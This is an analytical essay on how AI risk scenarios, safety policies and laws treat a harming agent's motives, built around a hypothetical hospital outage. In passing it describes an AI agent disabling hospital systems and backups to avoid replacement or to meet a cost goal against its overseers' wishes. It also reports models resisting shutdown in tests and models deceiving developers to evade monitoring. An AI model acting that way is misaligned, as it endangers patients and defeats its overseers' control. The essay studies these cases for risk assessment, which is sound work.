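# Why AI risk scenarios describe the harm in detail and the harming agent's motives vaguely

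## What a risk scenario contains: harm, pathway, agent and motive

A risk scenario describes how a harm could come about. People use scenarios to test an AI model, rank threats or write rules. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals skilled people across most mental work. They argue that developers can deal with most problems by watching for them and fixing them. That approach doesn't work for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, so developers have to work from descriptions of what might go wrong instead of from experience.

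A full description of a risk scenario has four parts: the harm, the pathway that leads to it, the harming agent (the person, group or AI system whose actions cause the harm) and the agent's motive. The motive is the easiest to leave out, because the scenario still makes sense without it.

### The hospital example

Suppose that someone uses an AI system to shut down the computers in a six-hospital network. In a version that describes only the outcome, the records system stays down for nine days, ambulances go to more distant emergency rooms, surgeons postpone 1,400 operations, and about forty patients die who would otherwise have lived.

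A longer version adds the harming agent, in this case two human attackers. They have ordinary office computer skills and $20,000, and they pay for access to a commercial AI model. The model finds a flaw in the hospitals' remote login, writes code that encrypts the records, and shows the pair how to reach the backups. A reader can now ask, for instance, whether the pair could have carried out the attack without the model.

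Nothing so far explains why they did it. If the pair want a ransom, they need hospitals that can pay, and they have some reason to return the records once paid. If they act from ideology, say because the network runs animal research, they will probably publish a statement, and money may not stop them. If one of them bears a grudge against the IT department that dismissed him, other hospitals are at little risk, but he may know passwords and habits that no outsider would. The flaw, the code, the nine days and the forty deaths can be the same with any of these motives.

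Now take away the attacker. The hospitals have an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, looking after their servers. One night it switches off the records system and disables the backups. At least four explanations fit:

- Pursuit of an assigned goal. Administrators told the agent to cut computing costs by a third, and the records system was the largest item on the bill. The agent had read enough of their emails to predict that they would object.
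- Self-preservation. The agent had found a plan to replace it on Monday, and the replacement needed the records system.
- Obedience to a badly worded instruction. An administrator had ordered the agent to isolate at once every machine with signs of infection, and a faulty scanner flagged all of them.
- Error. The agent took the live system for a retired copy with nearly the same name.

Different motives could produce identical commands in an agent's log. One motive can also arise from another. For example, an agent ordered to cut costs might resist being replaced because it could then no longer cut them.

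Investigators have had the same difficulty with real models. The 2026 post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes a test in which models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. A closer look showed that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction, although their behaviour had looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made the priority clear. Confusion can thus produce the same behaviour as misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on such investigations, argues more generally that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment.

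### Capability, propensity, goal, intention and motive

Harm is the damage itself, here the deaths and the lost operations. The pathway is the chain of steps from the first action to the harm. Capability is what an agent can do if it tries, and propensity is how readily it does something it can do, under stated conditions. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes the same distinction between capability evaluations, which measure what models can do, and alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether they will misbehave. If the hospital agent switches off the records system in 3 of 100 rehearsals, it has the capability, and its propensity under those conditions is about 3%. That figure doesn't show whether the cause was self-preservation, three errors or something else.

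In ordinary speech goal, intention and motive run together. A goal is the state of affairs that an agent's actions aim at. An intention is what the agent means to do in acting, whatever its reason. A motive is the reason why the agent pursues the goal or forms the intention. The human attackers share an intention and differ in the rest:

| Attacker | Intention | Goal | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom | Encrypt the records and stop the hospitals' work | A payment of $4 million | Gambling debts |
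| Ideology | The same | Closure of the animal research programme | Belief that such research is wrong |
| Grievance | The same | Disgrace of the IT director | Anger at a dismissal |

Knowing someone's motive does not tell you their goal. Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, and the philosopher Cassam point out in *‘Cause’ in the Terrorism Act 2000* (2025) that two supporters of the Palestinian cause may have different goals, since one may want a single state and the other two states. The cause may also be far removed from anything the act could achieve. The men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 supported the return of the caliphate, but their objective was to kill passengers. And a person can advance a cause for pay without believing in it.

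Criminal law similarly separates intent from motive. In the classic Canadian statement, from Lewis v. The Queen (1979) and reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, Justice Dickson defines intent as the exercise of free will to use certain means for a certain result, and motive as "that which precedes and induces the exercise of the will". This intent includes the immediate result as well as the means, so it overlaps with what the table lists under goal. Prosecutors ordinarily have to prove intent but not motive. The Judicial Council of California's *370. Motive* (2016), the state's standard jury instruction, still lets jurors consider that having a motive may tend to show guilt and lacking one may tend to show innocence. All three hospital attackers could therefore be convicted of the same computer crime, though detectives would still want to know which of the three they were looking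 for.

The rule has exceptions. Kaufman (2003), in *Motive, Intention, and Morality in the Criminal Law*, defends it but allows for offences that include a motive in their definition, such as hate crimes, and for defences that depend on one, such as duress. Another exception, in Part I of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, is relevant to the hospital. Under the Act, seriously disrupting an electronic system can be terrorism if the attacker intends to influence a government or intimidate the public, and acts to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The opponents of animal research might meet that test, but attackers who only want money would not.

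Binder (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent*, argues that the maxim that motive is irrelevant is wrong if motives are desires, because modern codes define both offences and defences by what the defendant desired. If "motive" covers only the mental states that the codes leave out, the maxim is true by definition and so empty. The objection also applies to risk scenarios, since a goal becomes a motive as soon as someone asks "why?" again. With people, these questions soon end because, as Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers*, nobody needs a further reason for wanting comfort, survival or the absence of pain. There is no agreed point at which to stop asking about an AI system.

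### In what sense an AI can have a motive

Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett had considered a person playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its moves from its program (the design stance) or from the physical state of its parts (the physical stance), but the best machines of the day were already too complex for either. It works better to take the intentional stance, which means asking what the most rational move would be, given the aim of winning and the position on the board. In the later essay's account of the method, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. The method works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. It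 also works in a small way on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

For the hospital agent, the method gives different predictions for different motives. A cost-cutting agent should target the most expensive machines, whether or not anyone plans to replace the agent. A self-preserving agent should interfere with whatever its replacement needs, however cheap. The method also covers the error, because Dennett's calculation includes misinformation, and an agent that believes it is looking at a retired copy acts sensibly in switching it off. The method does not cover a breakdown, such as a memory fault that scrambles commands, because Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction.

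Whether such a system really wants anything is a separate question. Dennett set it aside in 1971, defining these systems as ones whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, without claiming that they really have any. By 1981 he was making a stronger claim, that anything for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. By his own account, the claim had persuaded few people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that language models, the systems behind chatbots, may invite intentional descriptions, but that these descriptions are no evidence that the models have intentionality as such.

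*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An agent that seems to want to survive in one staged test may show no sign of that in the next.

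A modest definition of "motive" avoids most of this difficulty. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* describes motivations as simple factors, easy to describe, that help explain what a model does across a variety of contexts. An AI's motive is then the factor that explains and predicts its choice, whether or not the system feels anything. Sometimes nothing will meet this definition. The post itself allows that one circuit in a model might drive an act while another represents a negative judgement of it. But the definition makes claims about motive testable. A counterfactual test changes one feature of a scenario to see whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, anyone who attributes self-preservation to the hospital agent should expect it to leave the records system running if the administrators cancel the replacement.

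Such a test can detect factors that are not motives. *Why did my model do that*, by Aditya and Gerson, describes a model that was polishing a funding email when it found that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model sometimes disclosed this to the investors. The paper separates motivating factors, such as ethical concern, from enabling factors, such as the absence of any human who would catch the problem. In the hospital scenario, an empty control room at night would be an enabling factor. Putting a technician there might prevent the shutdown, but it would not explain why the agent attempted it.

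### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues divide risks from AI into four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, which they define more narrowly than most, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it will. Structural risks arise from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues separate the areas partly by "which actor, if any, has bad intent", because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI.

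The hospital attackers all fall under misuse, whether they want money, publicity or revenge. The cost-cutting agent that foresaw the objections and the self-preserving agent are both misaligned. The agent that confused two systems made a mistake. The badly worded instruction is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues would ask whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In their medical example of an extrinsic reason, staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only the digital records may decide badly. If the hospital agent had no way to tell that the scanner was faulty, its obedience was a mistake. If it had good evidence that the machines were healthy and knew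 that nobody wanted them off, but still followed the literal order, the shutdown counts as misalignment.

The scheme sorts risks partly by who intends harm, but not by why they intend it. "Bad intent" here is close to intention in the sense above, so an attacker who wants a ransom and one who holds a grudge fall into the same category. For AI systems, even ill intent is a loose description, because "knowingly" also covers biases that a model could not put into words. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is software that rejects a disproportionate share of loan applications from minority groups, and few people would say that such software means harm. The areas also overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a simpler split in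 a 2026 set of simulations. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a user's harmful request, and in agentic misalignment, it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions.

### What scenarios are for

How much of a scenario must be specified depends on its use. Developers begin with threat modelling, which means working out plausible pathways to severe harm and the damage to expect. Shah and colleagues include characterising attackers and their motivations, a practice from cybersecurity. Developers use threat modelling to set a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase an attacker's ability to cause severe harm. Evaluators then turn the pathway into tasks that they can run safely and whose scores don't depend on the attacker's motive. Because they cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon, they can instead check whether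 a model helps one pass a written test on making a pathogen. For the hospital scenario, they might ask a model to find a planted flaw in a copy of the login software.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. A real attacker might put in far more effort, so DeepMind's plan gives the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. How hard someone will try surely depends partly on motive, but the exercise accounts for motive only through this allowance for effort. When the feared adversary is the model itself, the testers instruct it or train it further to attempt harm, so they supply the motive themselves.

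Tests of what a model does unasked need a fuller scenario. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. These are stress tests, and it is a misreading to take them for ordinary interactions.

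In policy, a scenario gives the people who write a rule something specific to prevent. To write a rule that requires safeguards on any model above a certain level of hacking skill, they need to know only the harm, the pathway and the capability. A definition like the one in the Terrorism Act also requires a motive, because a court could not apply it to the hospital attack without knowing what cause, if any, the attackers meant to advance.

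## What current AI risk scenarios say about the agent

Many of the documents that shape AI risk scenarios are public, so readers can check whether they describe harms and skills in detail but leave out motives. AI developers describe attackers in their safety policies. Legislators in California and New York have defined catastrophic risk. Researchers at MIT have classified well over a thousand published risks by who causes them and whether the harm is intentional.

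### Attackers in developers' safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe harms, and what it will do if a model crosses a capability threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the twelve developers that had published such policies by 21 April 2026. Zhang copied out every description of an attacker in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Eight of the companies offer something to quote:

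| Developer | Attackers seeking CBRN weapons | Attackers planning cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor" |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| G42 | "individual with only introductory biology experience"; "a determined actor" | Users of "fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage"; "a determined actor" |
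| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | A malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with "3 months and $1m in compute" |
| Meta | "low and moderate skill actors"; "A group with extensive resources" | "human expert teams", who would need a month or more |
| Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor"; an expert with a PhD | A "low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
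| OpenAI | "'novice' actors"; "terrorists" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

Zhang found no description of an attacker in the policies of Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia. The entry for xAI is doubtful because it lists both "terrorists" and "N/A". The word "terrorists" has the same page number there as in OpenAI's entry, so it probably belongs only in OpenAI's.

Of the 24 entries, two for each company, fourteen give some measure of skill, resources or time. OpenAI's cyberattack entry gives only labels, though "professional" suggests skill. The other nine are empty, if both of xAI's count as empty. Skill is the most common measure and appears in twelve of the fourteen; the other two, both Google DeepMind's, mention only resources. Time appears only in the cyber entries of Magic and Meta, and Meta's month is the time human experts would need for work that the model could speed up.

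None of the 24 entries states a motive, though a few words hint at one. "Malicious" means that the attacker intends harm, which anyone reading about weapons of mass destruction would already assume. "Determined" indicates how strong the motive is but not what it is. "Terrorists" is the most informative, since most definitions of terrorism require a political, religious or ideological aim, but the word covers groups that want very different things. Zhang also quotes Meta's ambition to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", without explaining what the incentive might be.

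Zhang has a different complaint about these descriptions, that even the skills are vague. They don't specify what makes someone an expert or how much money a well-resourced group has. Evaluators need these details to design a realistic test. For example, whether they should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker could spend. Magic comes closest to providing these details, giving a level of education, a period and a budget in one sentence.

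The harm can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores company policies against set criteria. One policy covers capabilities that could "threaten national security" or pose "at-scale public safety risks". Its thresholds match the phrases that Zhang quotes from Microsoft. The policy scored 0% for defining the company's risk tolerance as a combination of scenarios and probabilities. The assessors wanted numbers of some kind, and the policy gives none for deaths or damage.

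Some of these policies have changed since the survey. The AI evaluation non-profit METR lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy in its tracker, *Published company policies*. That is three revisions after the version Zhang used, so the quotations from Anthropic may be out of date. Zhang also used Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, although version 3.1 had come out four days before the survey's cut-off date.

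The newer version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, for whatever reason. Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for them. It considers the risk from a model below every threshold acceptable, reasoning that the model lacks the capabilities to contribute much to a severe harm. Motive can enter only later and indirectly, when Google judges whether its safeguards are good enough. That judgment takes into account how often related events have happened, which depends partly on how often anyone has wanted to cause them.

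Google treats the model itself differently. For risks from misalignment and from AI that automates AI research, it considers "model propensities" as well as capabilities. A model that reaches the lower of the two thresholds in this area may still be acceptable if Google thinks it is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause serious harm through misalignment. The policy therefore includes an assessment of how inclined the AI is to cause harm, but no equivalent for human attackers. As with the hospital agent, though, knowing the AI's propensity doesn't establish its motive.

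### Zhang's taxonomy of attackers

Zhang proposes to replace loose terms such as "moderately skilled" with a standard profile built from six attributes:

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Ability to use, host and modify AI models | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Expertise in, say, biology, apart from any help from AI | None | Intuitive mastery |
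| Organisational capacity (C) | Structure of the group | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Equipment and facilities already available | What the public can obtain | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity (F) | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Duration of the effort, with preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

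Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five, which allows 12,500 profiles. Zhang drew most of the tiers from existing theories and scales, but based those for money and time on real cases. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The tiers for time draw partly on 272 cases from a study of American terrorism, in which about one attack in twenty took less than a day to plan. Motive is part of how cases are selected for terrorism datasets, but Zhang's scales leave it out.

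Motive is missing because of how Zhang built the taxonomy. The method, which comes from information systems research, requires the designer to choose one overarching property that every category must serve. Zhang chose "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries" who want to cause harm with AI. A wish for revenge may keep someone going, but it is not a capacity like money or a laboratory, so the taxonomy excludes it. Earlier scales made much the same choice. Google DeepMind's policy refers to one from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that ranks attackers by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time.

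In the introduction, Zhang recommends linking AI testing more closely to the cybersecurity tradition of studying attackers' strategies, objectives and constraints together, and never argues that motives are unimportant. The definition of time horizon refers to how long someone "pursues a harmful objective". The taxonomy therefore assumes that there is an objective but doesn't specify what it is. Zhang designed the matrix to accept new attributes, so a row for motive could be added without changing the others.

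Zhang's two worked examples show that the coding leaves out motive. The first, headed "Radicalized Graduate Researcher", is a microbiologist who works alone with access to a shared university laboratory. This person has little money, is ideologically committed and has pursued the plan for several months. The code is [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4], which means a person who can run their own AI model, has some specific expertise, works alone or with a few others, can use restricted facilities, has under $1,000 and will take between one and six months. Because the code doesn't record ideology, it would fit equally well a researcher who meant to blackmail the university or poison a rival.

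The second example is a criminal group of five who want money and have rented infrastructure and commercial hacking tools. Their code is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. Here the motive does affect the code, because Zhang explains T2, a time horizon between a day and a week, by the group's preference for quick payoffs. But a reader couldn't infer from T2 that the group wants money, because activists who wanted to disrupt an election the following weekend would be in the same tier.

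Even the capacities fit their codes only roughly. The researcher has minimal experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which sounds like S1. The criminals are coded I3 but rent their infrastructure, and Zhang reserves I3 for attackers who control their own. These mismatches matter because the scheme is meant to let different evaluators describe the same attacker in the same way.

Zhang's advice to evaluators follows almost entirely from the two parties' capacities. To represent the researcher, evaluators should recruit participants with expertise and test whether the model helps with planning. To represent the criminals, they should test over several sessions whether the model fills gaps in knowledge. If the two parties swapped only their motives, their targets would probably change, but it is hard to see why either test would need to change.

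### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill centred on the term "critical harm". The amendments replaced it with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

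The full texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match almost word for word on this point. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

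- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The laws' thresholds are much more exact than those in the company policies, but both legislatures wrote less about human attackers than the companies did. The clause on weapons covers help to anyone, whatever their skill, money or reasons. The findings that introduce California's law do mention "malicious uses and malfunctions", but New York's version of the same finding omits the phrase and refers only to capabilities.

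The clause on crimes identifies conduct that developers have to plan for and, if it leads to serious harm, report. It does not make the AI a criminal, but the AI's state of mind might still matter because the listed crimes involve more than outward acts. A technician who switches off the wrong server by accident has not committed murder, even if patients die, and theft ordinarily requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property.

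Neither law explains how to apply this mental element to a machine. Perhaps "conduct" covers only what the model does, and a court would ask whether a human who did the same with the usual guilty mind would be guilty. Or perhaps the court would have to find something in the AI that corresponds to intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) offers definitions that could serve the second approach. Ashton derives them from the various legal meanings of intent and keeps them semi-formal, because in Ashton's view the law should depend as little as possible on how an AI system works. Under either approach, a court could apply the clause without proof of motive, just as it can convict human attackers without it.

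In the hospital scenario, the forty deaths alone would not reach the threshold, but forty deaths and eleven serious injuries would. When the two human attackers use a model to find the flaw and write the code, they direct the attack themselves, so it probably falls outside the definition. The clause on cyberattacks applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight, and the clause on expert help covers only CBRN weapons. The result is the same whether the pair want a ransom, the end of animal research or revenge.

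For the hospitals' own AI agent, the reason it caused the harm could matter. If intent counts, an agent that foresaw the deaths and went ahead is closer to a murderer than one that confused two similar names. An agent that disabled the backups to prevent its own replacement may also have evaded its user's control, and the clause on evading control doesn't require a comparison with human crime.

The reporting rules in both laws come closest to naming an AI's goal. Developers must report a model that deceives them "to subvert the controls or monitoring", if it does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The rules specify this immediate purpose but not the model's further goal, which could be to survive, to finish a task or to do something else that its developer would have stopped.

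### Intent in the MIT AI Risk Repository

Company policies and these two laws deal only with the most severe harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that the researchers have since enlarged, provides the broadest evidence on AI risks in general. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published classifications. The researchers had enough information to code 1,480 of these risks by entity (who or what causes the risk), intent and timing.

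A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. It is unspecified if its source doesn't make the intent clear, which includes risks that could arise either way. In the latest figures, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional and 30% are unspecified. AI systems cause 42% of the risks and humans cause 38%. The remaining 20% come from an interaction between the two or have an unclear cause.

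Slattery and colleagues also publish figures for combinations of agent, intent and stage of a model's life. Across all stages, intentional acts by humans make up about 23% of all coded risks, and intentional acts by AI systems between 8% and 10%. (The second figure is a range because they leave out combinations below 2%.) So roughly three in five of the risks caused by humans are intentional, but only about one in five of those caused by AI systems. Writers on AI risk leave the intent unspecified for around three in ten of the risks caused by AI systems, about twice the rate for those caused by humans (roughly one in six).

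These shares reflect how people have written about AI risk, not how often the harms occur. A category that appears in ten classifications counts ten times. The researchers haven't yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way, and two coders could easily disagree about what a one-line description implies.

The coding omits motive, since it records whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal but not which goal or why. The two hospital attackers would count as "human, intentional" whether they wanted money, an end to animal research or revenge. The agent that cut costs and the agent that protected itself would both count as "AI, intentional" if they expected the harm. Its definition of intent is broader than the ordinary one, because it includes side effects that the agent foresaw but did not aim at.

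The repository's descriptions of its risk categories sometimes give more detail about motives. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes fraud as the use of AI "to gain a personal advantage over others", and propaganda as an attempt to manipulate politics, opinion and behaviour. The description of cyberattacks and weapons gives no reason why people would develop or use weapons "to cause mass harm". For AI systems that pursue their own goals, the description lists seeking power, self-proliferation and "other goals". It also gives possible sources of such goals, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

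### Where the claim holds and where it fails

The claim about motives holds for the documents that most influence how developers handle catastrophic misuse. Neither the policy entries in Zhang's survey nor the two state laws give the attacker's motive. In some cases the omission follows from the document's purpose, since Zhang and Google both set out to classify capabilities rather than motives.

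The other half of the claim, that scenarios describe harms and skills in detail, is only partly true. The laws contain precise figures for deaths and damage but almost nothing about who the attacker is. Several companies grade skill but describe the harm only loosely. More than a third of the entries don't describe an attacker at all. It would be more accurate to say that the scenarios lack detail in general, and most of all about motive.

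Much of the wider literature on AI risk does not leave the agent's motives vague. Classifications of AI risk make the intent clear in about 70% of cases, and the aim is often obvious for ordinary crimes such as fraud. Some work on severe risks also includes the agent's purposes. Chin's 2025 framework for catastrophic risks, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), lists intent first among its seven attributes. Cisco publishes a list of attackers' objectives, and PropensityBench gives the AI models it tests a stated motive.

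When an AI system causes the harm, it is often unclear whether the system intends anything, whereas readers of a scenario about a human attacker can usually assume the harm is intended and wonder only about the reason. The documents that do address an AI system's inclinations, such as Google's, mostly treat them as a question of how likely the harmful behaviour is.

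## Reasons to leave a human attacker's motive out

Zhang's taxonomy omits motives by definition, which doesn't show that they are unimportant, but four arguments might: intentions are hard to observe, a safeguard may work whatever the attacker wants, a large population probably contains someone willing, and naming a motive may mislead planners or stigmatise a group. American defence planners adopted a version of the first argument as policy in 2001, and homeland-security planners soon began planning for an attacker with no specified identity.

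### Intentions are hard to observe

The argument is that scenarios should describe an AI model's capabilities and leave out an attacker's intentions, because planners should build scenarios from things they can check. They can check what a model is capable of before its release, but not what a future attacker will intend.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) supports the second premise. It divides the assessment of misuse into three stages. Researchers first ask whether a model can help with a harmful task, then how well it does so compared with existing tools such as a search engine, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. They can do most of the work in the first two stages without knowing anyone's motives. The third stage depends on real cases, which come only after release and which the people involved try to hide.

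But Goldstein and Sastry say that attackers' skills and resources, like their intentions, are hard to determine. A laboratory can test the model's capability but not the attacker's. If motives should be left out because they are hard to observe, so should the "moderately skilled actor" in Amazon's policy. Tests of the model are also less conclusive than this argument requires. A model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed with better tools, more attempts or a better prompt. In one study that Goldstein and Sastry cite, putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance.

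Planners who leave an attacker's motive out of a scenario may still assume one without noticing. Goldstein and Sastry warn of mirroring, in which analysts expect adversaries to misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. They also report that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead came from criminals, who used encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual abuse material.

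Although this case could be a warning against guessing who the attacker is, a scenario with no attacker would not have helped the analysts predict the use either. They had prepared for intrusion when the actual use was concealment. Goldstein and Sastry recommend watching who misuses a system and for what, then revising the scenarios. That seems a better response to uncertainty about intentions than leaving intentions out for good.

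### Capabilities-based planning after 2001

The US military faced the same uncertainty on a larger scale. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a move from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. Until then, the department had designed its forces mainly for two wars, one in Northeast Asia and one in Southwest Asia. Now it would focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary might be or where the war might happen. The department reasoned that it could not know with confidence which countries or groups would threaten American interests "decades from now", but could anticipate the capabilities they might use.

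USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) criticises the change to capabilities-based planning as "intellectually lazy", since planners no longer had to study an actual enemy and the particular difficulties of fighting it. The essay says the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review was released a few days before the attacks of 11 September, but the review is dated 30 September. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, wrote in the foreword that the department had largely completed the review before the attacks, and that the attacks confirmed the need for a capabilities-based strategy.

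The criticism fits the slogan better than the review as a whole, because the Department of Defense still took intentions into account. Its plans for deterrence call for better intelligence on "adversaries' intentions, plans, strengths, and weaknesses". A country can buy ships without knowing whom it will fight, but it can hardly deter an adversary without some idea of what that adversary wants and fears losing.

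The case for capabilities-based planning also depended on how far ahead the department had to plan. Warships and aircraft stay in service for decades, during which enemies can change completely. An AI developer that expects to replace a model within a year or two has less reason to leave out attackers' motives, since many of the people who will try to misuse the model are probably already active.

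### The Universal Adversary

The Department of Homeland Security applied capabilities-based planning to terrorism and natural disasters. Its *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describe fifteen emergencies: twelve attacks, an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Officials used them to work out what federal, state and local agencies should be able to do.

The public first saw the scenarios in March 2005, when a draft appeared by mistake on a Hawaii state government website. Lipton (2005) reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Report Lists Possibilities for Terrorist Attacks and Likely Toll* that the draft named no terrorist groups and called the attackers the "Universal Adversary". The draft was much more specific about the harm, estimating that a chlorine tank explosion would kill 17,500 people. Terrorists spraying anthrax from a truck in five cities would expose 350,000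 people, of whom about 13,200 would die. According to Lipton, officials emphasized casualties so heavily because they wanted to know what demands each event would place on health and emergency services.

Leaving out an attacker's motive is reasonable when planning an emergency response. After an anthrax attack, hospitals need the same beds and antibiotics whatever the attackers wanted. The scenarios all follow one outline, which also has to fit an earthquake. Its headings cover deaths and injuries, property damage, disruption of services, economic impact and long-term health, but not motive.

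Jackson (2015), writing on terrorism, calls the Universal Adversary an "enemy cipher". The term fits the 2005 draft well, but the March 2006 version less so. In the later version's first scenario, two fictional radical Sunni groups, El-Zahir and Al Munsha'a Al Islamia, build a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb and take it by van to the business district of a large city. El-Zahir's members have spent ten years acquiring the uranium, partly through Pakistani scientists who share their ideology. The attackers want a symbolic target, but the scenario does not specify what they hope to achieve by destroying it.

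The department also prepared separate "prequels" with more information about the perpetrators, to help prevent attacks, while the main *National Planning Scenarios* were for planning the response to one. A companion volume, subtitled *Attack Timelines* (2006), describes a database on the Universal Adversary with six categories of terrorist threat, fifteen group profiles and dossiers on key individuals. Its attackers are groups or individuals with the "capability, motivation and intent" to carry out the attack. For some exercises, the department could use red teams trained to see the United States as terrorists would. The government blacked out the timelines before releasing the volume, so the public cannot tell how much they contain about motives.

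The planners thus said little about the attacker to people who treat the injured, and gave the details to people who try to stop the attack. *Building a Contingency Menu*, an article on homeland security, likewise argues against relying on threats or scenarios alone. It recommends combining the two in a capabilities-based process, because terrorists adapt and rely on surprise. AI developers write their safety policies mainly to prevent harm, so the prequels are a closer model for them than the casualty estimates.

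### Safeguards that work against every motive

A developer could reply that its own method of prevention works without information about the attacker. Suppose that an attack requires a capability which the attacker doesn't have, and that a safeguard keeps everyone from getting it. The attack will then fail whatever the attacker's reasons, so whoever designs the safeguard can ignore them. In the hospital scenario, a model that refuses to look for flaws in login software is as useless to the opponents of animal research as to the pair who want a ransom. (A similar claim about AI systems, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals would lead them to seek many of the same means.)

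The first assumption may be false of the attacker with a grudge. If his old passwords still work, he may not need a model to find a way in. His motive gives planners a clue to what he can already do. A safeguard that stops two strangers might not stop him, and planners are more likely to notice this if they have thought about who would hate the hospitals.

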